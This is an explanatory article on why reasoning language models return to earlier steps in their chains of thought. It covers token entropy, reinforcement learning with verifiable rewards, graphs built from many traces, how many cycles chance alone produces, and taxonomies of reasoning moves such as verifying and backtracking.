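# Reentrant reasoning: why reasoning models keep returning to the same steps

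## What it means for a model to return to a step

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, usually called a chain of thought, before it answers. One complete chain of thought is a trace. Some reasoning models also serve as agents, which take actions between thoughts, such as opening a file or running a test. An agent's trace includes those actions. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made reasoning models widespread from late 2024 onwards.

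When researchers run a reasoning model many times on one problem, the traces differ, but certain steps recur both within and across them. For example, a model re-checks a sum it has already done, or an agent reopens a documentation page it has already read. "Reentrant reasoning" is an informal label for this pattern. It differs from the programming sense of "reentrant", which describes a function that a program can interrupt partway through and safely call again before the first call has finished.

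### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The process is the same when the model reasons. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) stresses that reasoning traces "really are just text". The model has learned to write in a scratchpad before its final answer, with special markers that let the software detect where the scratchpad begins and ends. Companies with closed models usually hide the scratchpad from users, while users of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can read it in full.

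An earlier result remains available to the model in the text it has already written. Returns are puzzling partly because a model often derives such a result again a few paragraphs later.

### Why repeated runs differ

Most of the variation comes from the random pick. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the most probable tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

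The randomness is very unevenly spread. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the open model Qwen3-8B write over a million tokens on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. At each token they measured the entropy of the model's choice,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the tokens the model could have written and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. For about half the tokens it was below 0.01, so the next token was practically settled. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which is roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss (0.69, with natural logarithms). Among the most uncertain tokens were "wait", "however" and "suppose", words that open a new line of thought. The most certain ones tended to finish a word or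 a formula.

Two branches, which are continuations of the same prompt or partial trace, diverge at a fairly small number of points and are predictable in between. A return often begins at one of those points, since "wait" is a typical way to start a re-check.

Even temperature zero does not make runs identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The 1,000 responses contained 80 distinct texts. All of the responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round, so a different order gives a slightly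 different sum. That can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after it may then differ.

### What each stage of training trains

Pretraining, the first stage, produces a base model by adjusting the model's parameters to raise the probability of each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same objective to a smaller set of example traces. When a stronger model wrote the examples, as is often the case, this is called distillation, and the stronger model is the teacher and the model being trained is the student.

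Both stages train the model on a fixed dataset that it didn't generate, as *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) points out, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own text. In fine-tuning, a model therefore learns to return to earlier steps where its training examples do, while reinforcement learning can only strengthen or weaken returns that already appear in the model's samples, even if rarely.

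Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the variety that produces reasoning models, uses an automatic check to decide whether an answer is correct. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarizes it as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each question and adjusting the parameters towards the correct ones. In one example, the model must find the sum of the primes below 20. A short script ignores the working, extracts the final number from the response, and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise.

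DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the details for a real model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company trained by reinforcement learning straight from a base model. For each question the company sampled 16 traces. The reward depended on the correctness of the answer and on whether the reasoning sat between the right tags, and on nothing else. The algorithm then compared each trace with its group:

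A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where r is the reward of the trace. Suppose all 16 traces have the right format and 4 of them reach the right answer. Each correct trace then gets A ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one A ≈ −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct traces more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. There is one value of A for the whole trace, so a re-check that rescued the answer and a re-check that did nothing get the same credit if they occur in the same correct trace.

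### Returns, shared steps and verbatim loops

Researchers who study repetition first cut traces into steps, usually sentences or actions, and treat steps that do the same thing as the same step. In an invented example, an agent has to repair a failing call to a software library and makes three attempts from the same prompt.

| Attempt | Steps, in order |
|---|---|
| A | read error, suspect version, check documentation, edit, run test |
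| B | read error, suspect argument, run test, check documentation, edit, run test, check documentation |
| C | read error, search code, check documentation, run test |

The paths all differ, but their 16 steps include only 7 distinct ones, and 4 of the 16 are "check documentation". Researchers who pool hundreds of real traces also find fewer distinct steps than total steps.

An attempt returns to a step when it visits that step again after taking other steps. By this definition, attempts A and C contain no returns. Attempt B contains two, first when it reruns the test after editing and then when it goes back to the documentation. A step can also be shared, meaning that many otherwise different branches pass through it, without any attempt returning to it. "Check documentation" is a shared step, so the figure of 4 in 16 combines visits that come from sharing with a return. Three of those 4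 visits would remain even if no attempt had gone back to the documentation.

Pooling can also make it look as if a model returned to a step when it never did. Attempt C goes from the documentation to the test, and attempt B goes from the test to the documentation. A single graph of all three attempts, with an arrow for each move, therefore contains a cycle (documentation, test, documentation) that none of the attempts followed.

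Whether a step counts as a return depends largely on how coarsely one groups the steps. If attempt B opened a different page the second time, a strict reader would call it a new step. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a fairly strict rule, merging steps within a trace only if they express the same content or closely rephrase it. Even so, 10.8% of the steps had at least one such match, and a looser rule would produce more. The merged graphs could also contain cycles.

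Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, write a basic return as s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → s₁ → s₃. The model moves from s₁ to s₂, which looks unpromising, then goes back to s₁ with a sentence such as "Let's reconsider the geometric relationship" and tries s₃ instead. The second visit to s₁ differs from the first only in that the text now contains the failed attempt at s₂. If returning helps, this extra information is the likely reason.

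A verbatim loop differs in that the model repeats the same wording and does not get out by itself. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if some 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, appears in it at least 20 times. Attempt B falls far short of that threshold. But returning to a step in varying language can turn into a verbatim loop. On an AIME problem about pairing letters into two-letter words, a small model first kept re-deriving, in varying language, the fact that each word is a sorted pair. Later in the same trace, it began repeating a single statement of that fact and never stopped.

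### Four explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that models imitate text written by people, who also go back to things. Brandt, Guo and colleagues, in *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming* (2009), watched 20 Stanford students build a web chat room. On average, the students used the web in 18 separate sessions, which took up 19% of their programming time. Half the sessions lasted under 47 seconds, and in the shortest ones the students often looked up syntax that they knew in outline but hadn't bothered to memorise. If such habits show up in what people write, a model that learns to predict that text may pick them up.

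The imitation explanation predicts that returns exist before any reinforcement learning and vary with the text a model was trained on. Consistent with this, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports that the small model Qwen-2.5-3B showed checking and backtracking from the start, while Llama-3.2-3B lacked them. But imitation can teach returns only if the text includes the author's dead ends, and much published working, such as textbook proofs, leaves them out.

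According to the reward explanation, reinforcement learning makes returns more frequent because they help the model reach correct answers. If so, returns should increase during this training, and increase most where they raise success. The word "wait" did suddenly become more frequent partway through the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though the model was not directly rewarded for using it.

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that this can happen in a simple mathematical setting, where reasoning means finding a path through a graph. The graph has W branches, each with K stages in a row, and each stage has L parallel edges. A model fine-tuned only on the shortest correct paths gets no examples of leaving a wrong branch, so its retreat remains a random walk. Because more edges lead back in than out, it keeps drifting towards the dead end,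 and reaching a target takes on the order of W × L^K moves. A model trained by reward for reaching the target, with a penalty for length, learns to retreat directly and needs on the order of W × K moves. With three branches, three stages and five edges, that is 375 moves against 9, ignoring constant factors.

Still, a return that becomes more common during reinforcement learning is not necessarily useful. Training rewards whole traces, so it can also preserve what *Vestigial reasoning in RL* calls vestigial reasoning, patterns that correlated with high reward at some point in training but serve no purpose for the model. Reinforcement learning also need not make returns more common. Zhang and colleagues prove that under ordinary reinforcement learning, where the task is fixed and known, a policy that never goes back can always do as well as any other. In the extreme case, such a policy just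 memorises the answers to the training questions.

According to the task-demand explanation, any competent solver would return to earlier steps, whatever its training, because doing so helps it solve the task. Suppose the answer is in one of four places, each equally likely. A solver that commits to one place succeeds a quarter of the time, while one that can recognize failure and go back to try another always succeeds eventually. A solver that already knew where the answer was would have no reason to return. If this explanation is right, very different kinds of solver should return to earlier steps, do so more often when they are less certain, and perform worse when they are prevented from returning.

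*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons in internal numerical states without writing anything down. The model settled on one answer and later switched to another in 32% of cases. A habit of wording cannot explain these reversals, because they involve no words. The model's accuracy was 34% higher in the cases with a reversal than in the rest, but this is only a correlation, and the two groups of cases may differ in other ways.

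One explanation is imperfect learning. Pipis and colleagues observe that going back is often easy to learn, because it looks much the same in every problem, while the right next step depends on the problem. Suppose the teacher's traces take the right next step 70% of the time and go back 30% of the time. A student that has not learned which of five candidate steps is right will split the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Going back keeps its 30% and becomes the most likely choice, so at temperature zero the student goes back every time. If this explanation is right, returns should be more common where the next step is hard to learn, students should return more than their teachers, and many of these returns should achieve nothing.

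All four explanations can be partly true, and the causes they describe contribute to one another. Programmers check documentation because the task calls for it, and some of their writing shows this. A base model may learn the habit from that text, and reinforcement learning may strengthen it. Wei and Kim also prove that a model can learn efficient backtracking by imitating the traces of a reward-trained model. A student model may therefore return to steps because rewards taught its teacher to, even if it received no rewards itself, and it may return too often because it learned the rest of the teacher's behaviour badly.

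Any of these explanations could fit the last step of attempt B. If the second test failed with a new error message, going back to the documentation was a sensible way to find out what the message meant. If the test passed, the agent had nothing left to look up, and habit or a leftover from training is the more likely explanation.

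## Graphs built from many traces

Researchers can rarely tell from a single trace like attempt B whether the model regularly goes back to a step or just happened to do so in that run. They therefore sample many traces and merge them into a reasoning graph. Each node is a group of similar steps, and each edge is a move from one group to another that occurs in at least one trace. Each trace is then a walk through the graph, and a node that many walks pass through is a hub. In a graph of the three repair attempts, "check documentation" would be a hub.

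Some researchers group steps by the content of the text, one problem at a time, while others group them by the model's internal state, across hundreds of problems. The resulting graphs look similar, but a cycle can mean different things depending on how the steps were grouped.

### Merging a thousand traces on one problem

Global chain-of-thought analysis treats all the traces a model might write for one prompt as a single object. It approximates this object by sampling 1,000 traces. The prompts are short maths problems and riddles, and most of the traces come from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

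Such a collection contains the same ideas over and over in slightly different words. "2 divides product: yes" and "So product divisible by 2", for example, are the same step. To merge them, the software first cuts each trace into chunks. A sentence can contain several ideas, so the researchers wrote a decision tree that splits it into separate facts, calculations and checks. (Plain sentences turned out to work about as well.)

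An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the chunks are, with 1 meaning the vectors point in the same direction. The software starts with each chunk in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. It measures the similarity of two clusters by their least similar pair of chunks, one from each cluster, and stops when that similarity is below 0.75 for every pair of clusters.

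This rule is so strict that it misses some paraphrases, so the language model GPT-4o-mini compares samples from pairs of clusters whose average similarity is above 0.75 and labels each pair as a match or not. These labels can conflict, since the model may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. Another algorithm resolves these conflicts by forming groups in which at least about half of the possible pairs are labeled as matches.

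The researchers adopted the stricter rules after an earlier version failed. That version merged any two steps that were similar enough, so a chain of similar steps could link two that had nothing in common, and a single cluster sometimes contained completely unrelated ideas. A trace passing through such a cluster would seem to return to the same step repeatedly, even though it was doing something new each time.

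Across six test problems, traces averaged 316 tokens and were converted into an average of 33 nodes. The graphs were about 29 kilobytes each, 35 times smaller than the traces they came from. The drop from 316 tokens to 33 nodes is weak evidence of repetition. It works out to roughly ten tokens per node, about the length of a short sentence, so splitting the text into chunks would produce most of the drop without any merging. The 35-fold reduction is better evidence, since a graph stores a step once however many traces contain it. But that reduction reflects both steps that different traces share and steps that one trace repeats.

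### Predicting answers from the graph

The same procedure would produce a graph from any text, even meaningless text. To test whether their graphs captured anything real, the researchers used them to predict how unfinished traces would end.

They cut about 100 traces per problem at random points and had the model continue each one 150 times. The task was to predict the share of continuations that reached the right answer. The graph's prediction came from the 20 complete traces that best matched the unfinished one, meaning they passed through many of the same nodes in the same order. Each matching node added a weight of 1 − H to the match score, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the split between right and wrong answers among the traces passing through it. If half of those traces ended correctly, the node doesn't help predict the outcome, and its weight is 0. If 90% did, H is 0.47 and the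 weight is 0.53.

The researchers compared this with five other methods. Two used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which made predictions from the unfinished trace alone or after also reading 20 complete traces. The other three directly compared embeddings of whole traces, sentences or chunks, without clustering them. On average over the six test problems, the graph had the lowest error, and Gemini with 20 traces did about as well. A constant guess of 50% beat the other four methods.

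The researchers acknowledge that none of the methods was very good. The graph did much better than the unclustered methods on unfinished traces that nearly always led to the same outcome. The unclustered methods did better when the outcome was close to even, but mainly because they almost always predicted between 30% and 50%.

The test is modest evidence that the clusters capture where a trace is heading. The researchers removed or changed parts of the prediction method one at a time, such as the entropy weights, but did not try removing repeated visits from the traces, so the test is not evidence that returns matter.

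### Switching between strategies

The same researchers also built much coarser graphs, whose nodes are whole strategies. Gemini 3 read about 100 traces on a problem and listed the strategies in them, with keywords typical of each. Software then searched all 1,000 traces for those keywords and labelled each stretch of text with a strategy. A strategy had to last at least a couple of sentences to count, so that a stray keyword wouldn't register as a switch.

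Their "hex" problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. One strategy is to convert it to decimal, which gives 419,430. This lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so the answer is 19. The other is to write each of the five base-16 digits as four binary digits, which gives 20 digits. The first 6 becomes 0110, and dropping its leading zero leaves 19.

Either strategy is enough on its own, yet many traces alternated between them. With the strategies labelled 0 and 1, one trace ran 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which contains three returns, and another ran 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which contains five. Each sequence comes from a single trace, so pooling traces cannot have created these returns.

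The researchers interpret the switching as re-checking, which is plausible, because reaching 19 by two independent routes justifies more confidence than reaching it by one. But the labels can't confirm this, because the same label can apply to calculating the decimal value again and to merely discussing the earlier conversion.

Other problems had a known structure, which allowed the researchers to check the method. One was to find the minimum of x² + y² when x + y = 10. Calculus, completing the square and a standard inequality all lead to x = y = 5, and the traces did converge on x = y from several directions, making it a hub that reflected the mathematics of the problem. Many traces also moved between this step and the inequality, which the researchers take to be the model's preferred way of verifying the result.

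However, two models can return to different steps on the same task. Given a + b = 7 and ab = 10, a solver can find a³ + b³ in several ways. Many gpt-oss-20b traces reached the final arithmetic and then went back to an earlier strategy to check it. Traces from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often switched between two strategies and never used the fact that a and b are the roots of a quadratic equation, which gpt-oss-20b did use. If the task alone determined when to return, the two models' graphs should have looked more alike. This is only one problem, but the difference suggests that training also affects which steps a model goes back to.

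### Cycles in a model's internal states

In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built graphs from the numbers inside the model rather than the meaning of its text. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state. Minegishi and colleagues treated each line of a trace as a step and averaged the hidden states of its tokens. Their main results use a layer 90% of the way through the model. They pooled the steps from all the questions in a dataset and grouped them with K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, K, so that each point belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. K was 200 by default. Each trace became a path through these clusters.

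They define a cycle as a repeated visit to a node, not counting consecutive steps at the same node. This is close to the definition of a return, but the large difference is that the clusters cover all the questions together and so represent kinds of step. One cluster includes both "First leg: 10 × 30 = 300" and a multiplication of 120 by 1.157625, another gathers additions, and a third gathers lines that begin with "Wait". A trace that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and then multiplies two new ones has completed a cycle without going back to any earlier step.

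The table shows the share of traces with at least one cycle. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH500 has harder competition problems, and AIME 2024 has the 30 problems from that year's contest.

| Dataset | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| MATH500 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

On AIME, with one trace per problem, the shares correspond to 28 traces versus 10. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that cycles become more common as problems get harder. That holds for the distilled model, but in the base model the share fell from GSM8K to MATH500 before rising on AIME.

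They also recorded the largest number of repeated visits to any one node, which averaged about five in the distilled model, and measured the diameter of each graph. The diameter is the longest of the shortest routes between pairs of nodes, where the length of each move is the distance between cluster centres. They interpret a large diameter as broad exploration, but for traces of equal length, returns tend to make the diameter smaller. If every move has length 1, a five-step trace with no returns has a diameter of 4, while the path a, b, c, b, d has a diameter of 2, because the return to b provides a shortcut. The distilled model had both more cycles and larger diameters, a combination that longer traces would produce.

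A third measure, the small-world index, is high when a node's neighbours tend to be connected to each other and any node is only a few moves from the rest. According to the abstract, it is about six times the base model's level. This is not independent evidence, because a trace that never revisits a node is a simple line, in which no two neighbours of a node are connected, so its index is zero.

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that cycles improve reasoning, partly because larger distilled models had both higher cycle counts and higher accuracy on AIME. But larger models differ in many other ways, and one of their own results conflicts with this pattern. Every trace from the 14-billion-parameter model contained a cycle, a higher share than for the 32-billion-parameter model, but the 14-billion-parameter model was less accurate. The researchers attribute its extra cycles to traces that sometimes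 switched between languages.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on two versions of s1, a set of 1,000 example traces. The newer version produced graphs with larger diameters and a better model, which solved 17 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 (56.7%), compared with 15 (50.0%) for the model trained on the older version.

Even if the extra cycles are real, the comparison does not show whether the distilled model copied them from its teacher or acquired them through imperfect learning. Distinguishing the two requires comparing training methods, and other researchers have built similar graphs to do this.

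### How many cycles chance produces

A long enough trace contains cycles even if its steps are random. This is a version of the birthday problem, in which a surprisingly small group is likely to include two people with the same birthday.

Suppose a trace has T steps, and each falls at random on one of K equally likely nodes. There are T(T − 1)/2 pairs of steps. T − 1 of them are adjacent and don't count, which leaves (T − 1)(T − 2)/2. Each remaining pair lands on the same node with probability 1/K, so the expected number of matches is (T − 1)(T − 2)/2K. When matches are rare and nearly independent, the probability of at least one is about

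P = 1 − exp(−(T − 1)(T − 2)/2K).

With K = 200, about a sixth of 10-step traces contain a cycle by chance, as do 57% of 20-step traces and over 99% of 60-step traces. The number of pairs of steps grows with the square of the length, so a trace twice as long has about four times as many pairs that could match.

One can also run the formula backwards and ask how long random traces would have to be to match the observed shares.

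| Dataset | Steps needed for the distilled model's share | Steps needed for the base model's share |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 21 | 9 |
| MATH500 | 25 | 6–7 |
| AIME 2024 | 34 | 14 |

These traces are fairly short. Each step is one line, and a reasoning model often writes hundreds of lines on an AIME problem. Trace length could therefore explain the whole difference between the models. It could also explain the rise with difficulty, since reasoning models usually write more on harder problems.

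Minegishi and colleagues do not compare the models at equal trace lengths or against randomly shuffled traces. The cycle-detection code in their paper also stops at any repeated node, even an adjacent one, unless an earlier stage has already removed adjacent repeats. If adjacent repeats count, chance alone would produce a cycle in about 20% of 10-step traces and 61% of 20-step traces.

Assuming that all nodes are equally likely is also generous, because random matches are more frequent when some nodes are more likely than others. Suppose that 10 of the 200 clusters receive half of all steps, and the other 190 share the rest evenly. Two random steps then match with probability 0.026 instead of 0.005, the same as with 38 equally likely clusters. About 60% of 10-step traces would contain a cycle by chance.

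This does not prove that length explains the result, because real steps are not random draws. A solver that makes steady progress may revisit nodes less often than chance would predict, so even an unremarkable total could include returns that chance does not explain. A fairer test would be to build artificial traces of the same lengths by drawing steps at random from the model's own pool, then check whether the real traces contain more cycles.

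Later work with the same graph measures was inconclusive. In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected traces from eight models on 180 AIME problems. They scored how closely the steps matched human experts' solutions, using an algorithm adapted from one that biologists use to align genetic sequences. Together, the graph measures explained an average of only 6.4% of the variation in a model's scores. Traces with a loop scored slightly lower, by 0.022, compared with an average score of about 0.43.

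That counts against the view that cycles improve reasoning, but length may be responsible here too. The regression has no separate term for the number of steps, though it does include the diameter, which partly tracks length, so it controls for length to some extent. The larger problem is that Tan and colleagues clustered each trace on its own, into 200 clusters or as many clusters as it had steps, whichever was smaller. In a trace of up to 200 steps, nearly every step gets its own node, and only steps with practically identical embeddings can produce a loop. In a longer trace, at least two steps must share a node, and the program counts that as a loop even if they are adjacent. The loop measure is therefore largely a test of whether a trace has more than 200 steps.

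### How cluster size creates and hides returns

Whether a trace contains a return can depend on the number of clusters. A trace cannot return if all its steps belong to one cluster, because it never leaves that cluster, or if every step has its own cluster. Between these extremes, coarse clusters tend to create returns and fine ones tend to hide them.

In the hex problem, for example, grouping chunks by strategy gives the trace 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which contains three returns. Grouping them by content might give no returns, if each new decimal conversion multiplied the digits in a different order, or dozens, if the model kept restating that a hex digit takes four binary places.

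Minegishi and colleagues repeated their GSM8K analysis with 50, 100 and 200 clusters to test how much the result depends on the number of clusters. The last column of the table adds the value expected by chance for traces of 20 steps if all nodes are equally likely.

| Clusters | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 20 random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
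| 200 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

The gap between the models persists at every setting, which makes it more credible. The figures in the main comparison, 0.61 and 0.13, match the row for 100 clusters rather than the stated default of 200. If the main results did use 100 clusters, random traces could be about 30% shorter than calculated above and still match those figures.

The shares also change much less than the simple chance formula predicts. Random traces would need about 20 steps to produce the distilled model's share with 200 clusters, but only 11 or 12 with 50. The same traces can't have both lengths, so uniform random steps describe the model's behavior poorly.

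This is not yet evidence that models return deliberately. If a dataset mixes very short traces, which rarely repeat a node, with very long ones, which nearly always do, the overall share will barely change as the clusters change. A few clusters that stayed very popular at every setting would have a similar effect, because random matches would depend mostly on them. A breakdown by trace length would help distinguish these effects from a real tendency to go back.

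A hidden state depends on all the preceding text as well as the current line, so a repeated sentence has a different hidden state each time the model writes it. If the context affects the states strongly enough, they may fall into different clusters. Clustering by text alone avoids this problem, but it also ignores any information added between the two occurrences.

Tan and colleagues add that changing the embedding model, the way the text is split or the distance measure can create or remove cycles even when the trace's logic stays the same. A count of returns is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule that produced it. The count is more convincing if it stays similar under several reasonable rules and if someone has read a sample of the supposed returns to check whether the model did go back.

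### Frequent steps and useful steps

Even a perfect graph would only record where traces went, not what effect each step had. Suppose 90% of the traces that pass through a re-checking node end with the right answer, compared with 60% of the others. The re-check may have corrected mistakes, or the model may re-check mainly when it already has a sound solution, in which case deleting the step would change nothing.

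Conversely, if a model returns to earlier steps mostly when it is in trouble, traces with returns can do worse than traces without them, even if every return improves the odds. More traces would make these percentages more precise but would not show the direction of causation.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures how the chance of success changes as a trace proceeds on competition mathematics problems. It defines the potential of a given part of a chain of thought as how much that part raises the likelihood of a correct completion. The potential often fell because traces went off on tangents. It also had sharp spikes, some of which were insights and others hard to interpret. A pooled graph could give a tangent and an insight equally prominent nodes if equally many traces passed through them, even if the tangent lowered the chance of success and the insight raised it.

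Resampling, which the graph's developers used only to score their predictions, can also measure whether a return improves the odds of a correct answer. The model continues a trace many times from just before the return, then many times from just after it. If 70% of the continuations are correct from both points, the return did not improve the odds in that trace, even if many other traces contain a similar return.

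## The small set of moves that traces share

A graph built from the text's content covers only one problem, since a step such as "x = y" has no counterpart in a trace about hexadecimal digits. To compare traces across problems and models, researchers label each step by its function, such as calculating, checking or trying another approach. Like Minegishi and colleagues' clusters, these labels name kinds of step, so a repeated label does not necessarily mean that the model has returned to an earlier step.

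### Bloom, reconstruction and rumination

One early set of labels comes from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which found that DeepSeek-R1's traces followed a regular sequence. The model first restates the problem. In the "bloom cycle", it breaks the problem into parts and works through to a first answer. In the "reconstruction cycles" that follow, it reconsiders something from the bloom, often after "wait" or "alternatively". Finally, it commits to an answer.

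To test the scheme, the researchers had GPT-4o label 400 traces from four kinds of task, then inspected the labels. Restating the problem and making the final decision each took the model about the same time in every task. The tasks differed mainly in how long it spent on reconstruction.

Some reconstruction cycles were "re-blooms", in which the model broke the problem down in a new way and followed it to an answer. In others, it started on a new idea but dropped it partway. The clearest returns to earlier steps were the cycles that Marjanović and colleagues call rumination, in which the model went back over an idea it had already examined. One problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs in total if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 correctly answered 3, then questioned the wording three times and got 3 each time.

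Reconsidering can also cast doubt on a correct answer. Another problem was to count the ways 8 people can sit around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas must sit together. R1 first treated the three as a block and got 720, which is right. It then fixed Pierre's seat, put the other two on either side of him and got 240, which is too low because it leaves out the arrangements with Pierre at one end of the trio. R1 returned to 240 in the thirteenth cycle, and by the twentieth it had a new answer, 480.

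Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination as the share of five-word sequences in a trace that were repeats. This share rose with the difficulty of the maths problem. Longer texts tend to repeat more phrases, so length may explain part of the rise, although rumination did not track length across the four tasks.

Not every reasoning model follows this plan. In a later comparison, Qwen3 reasoned much like R1, but OpenAI's gpt-oss had a very different pattern. Marjanović and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek filtered and partly corrected the traces it trained R1 on, so some of the regularity may come from choices about training data.

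### Loops and forward paths

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, took their labels from research on people. The education researcher Alan Schoenfeld filmed students and mathematicians thinking aloud as they solved problems, and divided their work into episodes labeled read, analyze, plan, implement, explore, verify and monitor. "Monitor" covers remarks about one's own progress, such as noticing that a calculation is getting messy. Li and colleagues added an eighth label, "answer".

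GPT-5 labelled 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while working on 100 olympiad-level problems. On a sample of 7,067 sentences that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 86% of the time. The table shows how three pairs of related models divided their tokens.

| Model | Implement | Explore | Verify | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning mode | 36.9% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 12,931 |
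| Qwen-3-32B, standard mode | 65.8% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 2,649 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 37.5% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 9,957 |
| Phi-4 | 64.1% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 1,316 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.5% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 9,598 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.6% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 700 |

The first pair is a single model in two modes, so the model can write either way, and the mode determines which.

Li and colleagues also looked for short sequences of labels that distinguish reasoning traces from other responses. The most distinctive were loops, such as from exploring to monitoring and back, or from verifying to exploring again. Non-reasoning models mostly moved towards implementation. But the comparison recorded only whether a trace contained a sequence, and reasoning traces were often several times longer, so it has the same weakness as the counts of cycles. The shares in the table are better evidence, because a longer trace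 doesn't automatically have a larger share of verification.

Even reasoning models rarely include these loops and dead ends in their final answers. For OpenAI's o1-mini, whose reasoning users cannot see, exploration made up 0.7% of the visible response, about as little as in a non-reasoning model.

Qwen-3-32B in reasoning mode used 56% of its tokens for verification on 50 grade-school problems, compared with 10.5% on the olympiad problems. If models verify because they are uncertain, the easy problems should have led to less verification. Easy problems need little calculation, so checks can fill a larger share of the response even if they are no longer than those on hard problems. But DeepSeek-R1 used only 8% of its tokens for verification on the same 50 problems, so the ease of the task cannot fully explain Qwen's result.

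### Seven operators from the first three words

In both of these schemes, people chose the categories first. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) argue that categories chosen this way tend to fit particular models or subjects too closely, so they derived theirs from the traces. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning.

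Lee and colleagues' method uses the first three words of a sentence, such as "let me verify". They counted a phrase as a signal if it opened sentences in at least 100 traces, appeared in at least three benchmarks and consisted of common words. This left 5,464 phrases, which an algorithm clustered by meaning into seven groups, called operators. They class four operators as committal, because these move the solution forward, and three as reflective.

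| Operator | Type | Typical opening | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating | committal | "let me check" | starts a new operation |
| Grounding | committal | "the question is" | refers to given facts |
| Inferring | committal | "so the answer" | draws a conclusion |
| Constraining | committal | "so we need" | states a necessary condition |
| Qualifying | reflective | "but the problem" | adds a caveat |
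| Hypothesizing | reflective | "for example if" | tries out a possibility |
| Backtracking | reflective | "wait let me" | signals a possible error |

All seven operators occurred in every model and every benchmark. Three language models, given only descriptions of the operators and typical phrases, chose the same operator as the algorithm for 70–76% of the passages they were shown, compared with 14% expected from random guessing.

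Because the label depends on a passage's opening words, it can miss what the rest of the passage does. In one trace about the roots of an equation, the algorithm labelled "But wait, the equation is a quartic" as backtracking, even though the passage introduced a new point, that the equation should have four roots, instead of returning to an earlier one.

Backtracking passages were nearly always short, and the next passage most often began a fresh attempt. To find out how far back the reasoning model went, Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify 1,294 of these passages in traces on graduate-level science questions. In 85.4% of them, the reasoning model re-checked a single calculation, fact or claim, and in 12.8% it reopened a particular case or part of the problem. It changed its overall strategy in only 1.6%. Strategy switches like those in the hex problem were therefore rare on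 these questions, or at least rarely began with "wait".

### How the moves relate to correct answers

Correct traces generally contained more committal operators and incorrect traces more reflective ones, but the difference depended on how hard the problem was. Lee and colleagues called a problem easy if more than two-thirds of the models solved it and hard if fewer than a third did. They then subtracted the share of reflective operators from the share of committal operators.

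| Problems | Gap in correct traces | Gap in incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 44.2 points | 7.5 points |
| Hard | 30.4 points | 34.9 points |

The difference on hard problems is small enough to be chance (p = 0.15). But towards the end of incorrect traces on these problems, models drew more conclusions relative to the possibilities they considered than they did towards the end of correct ones.

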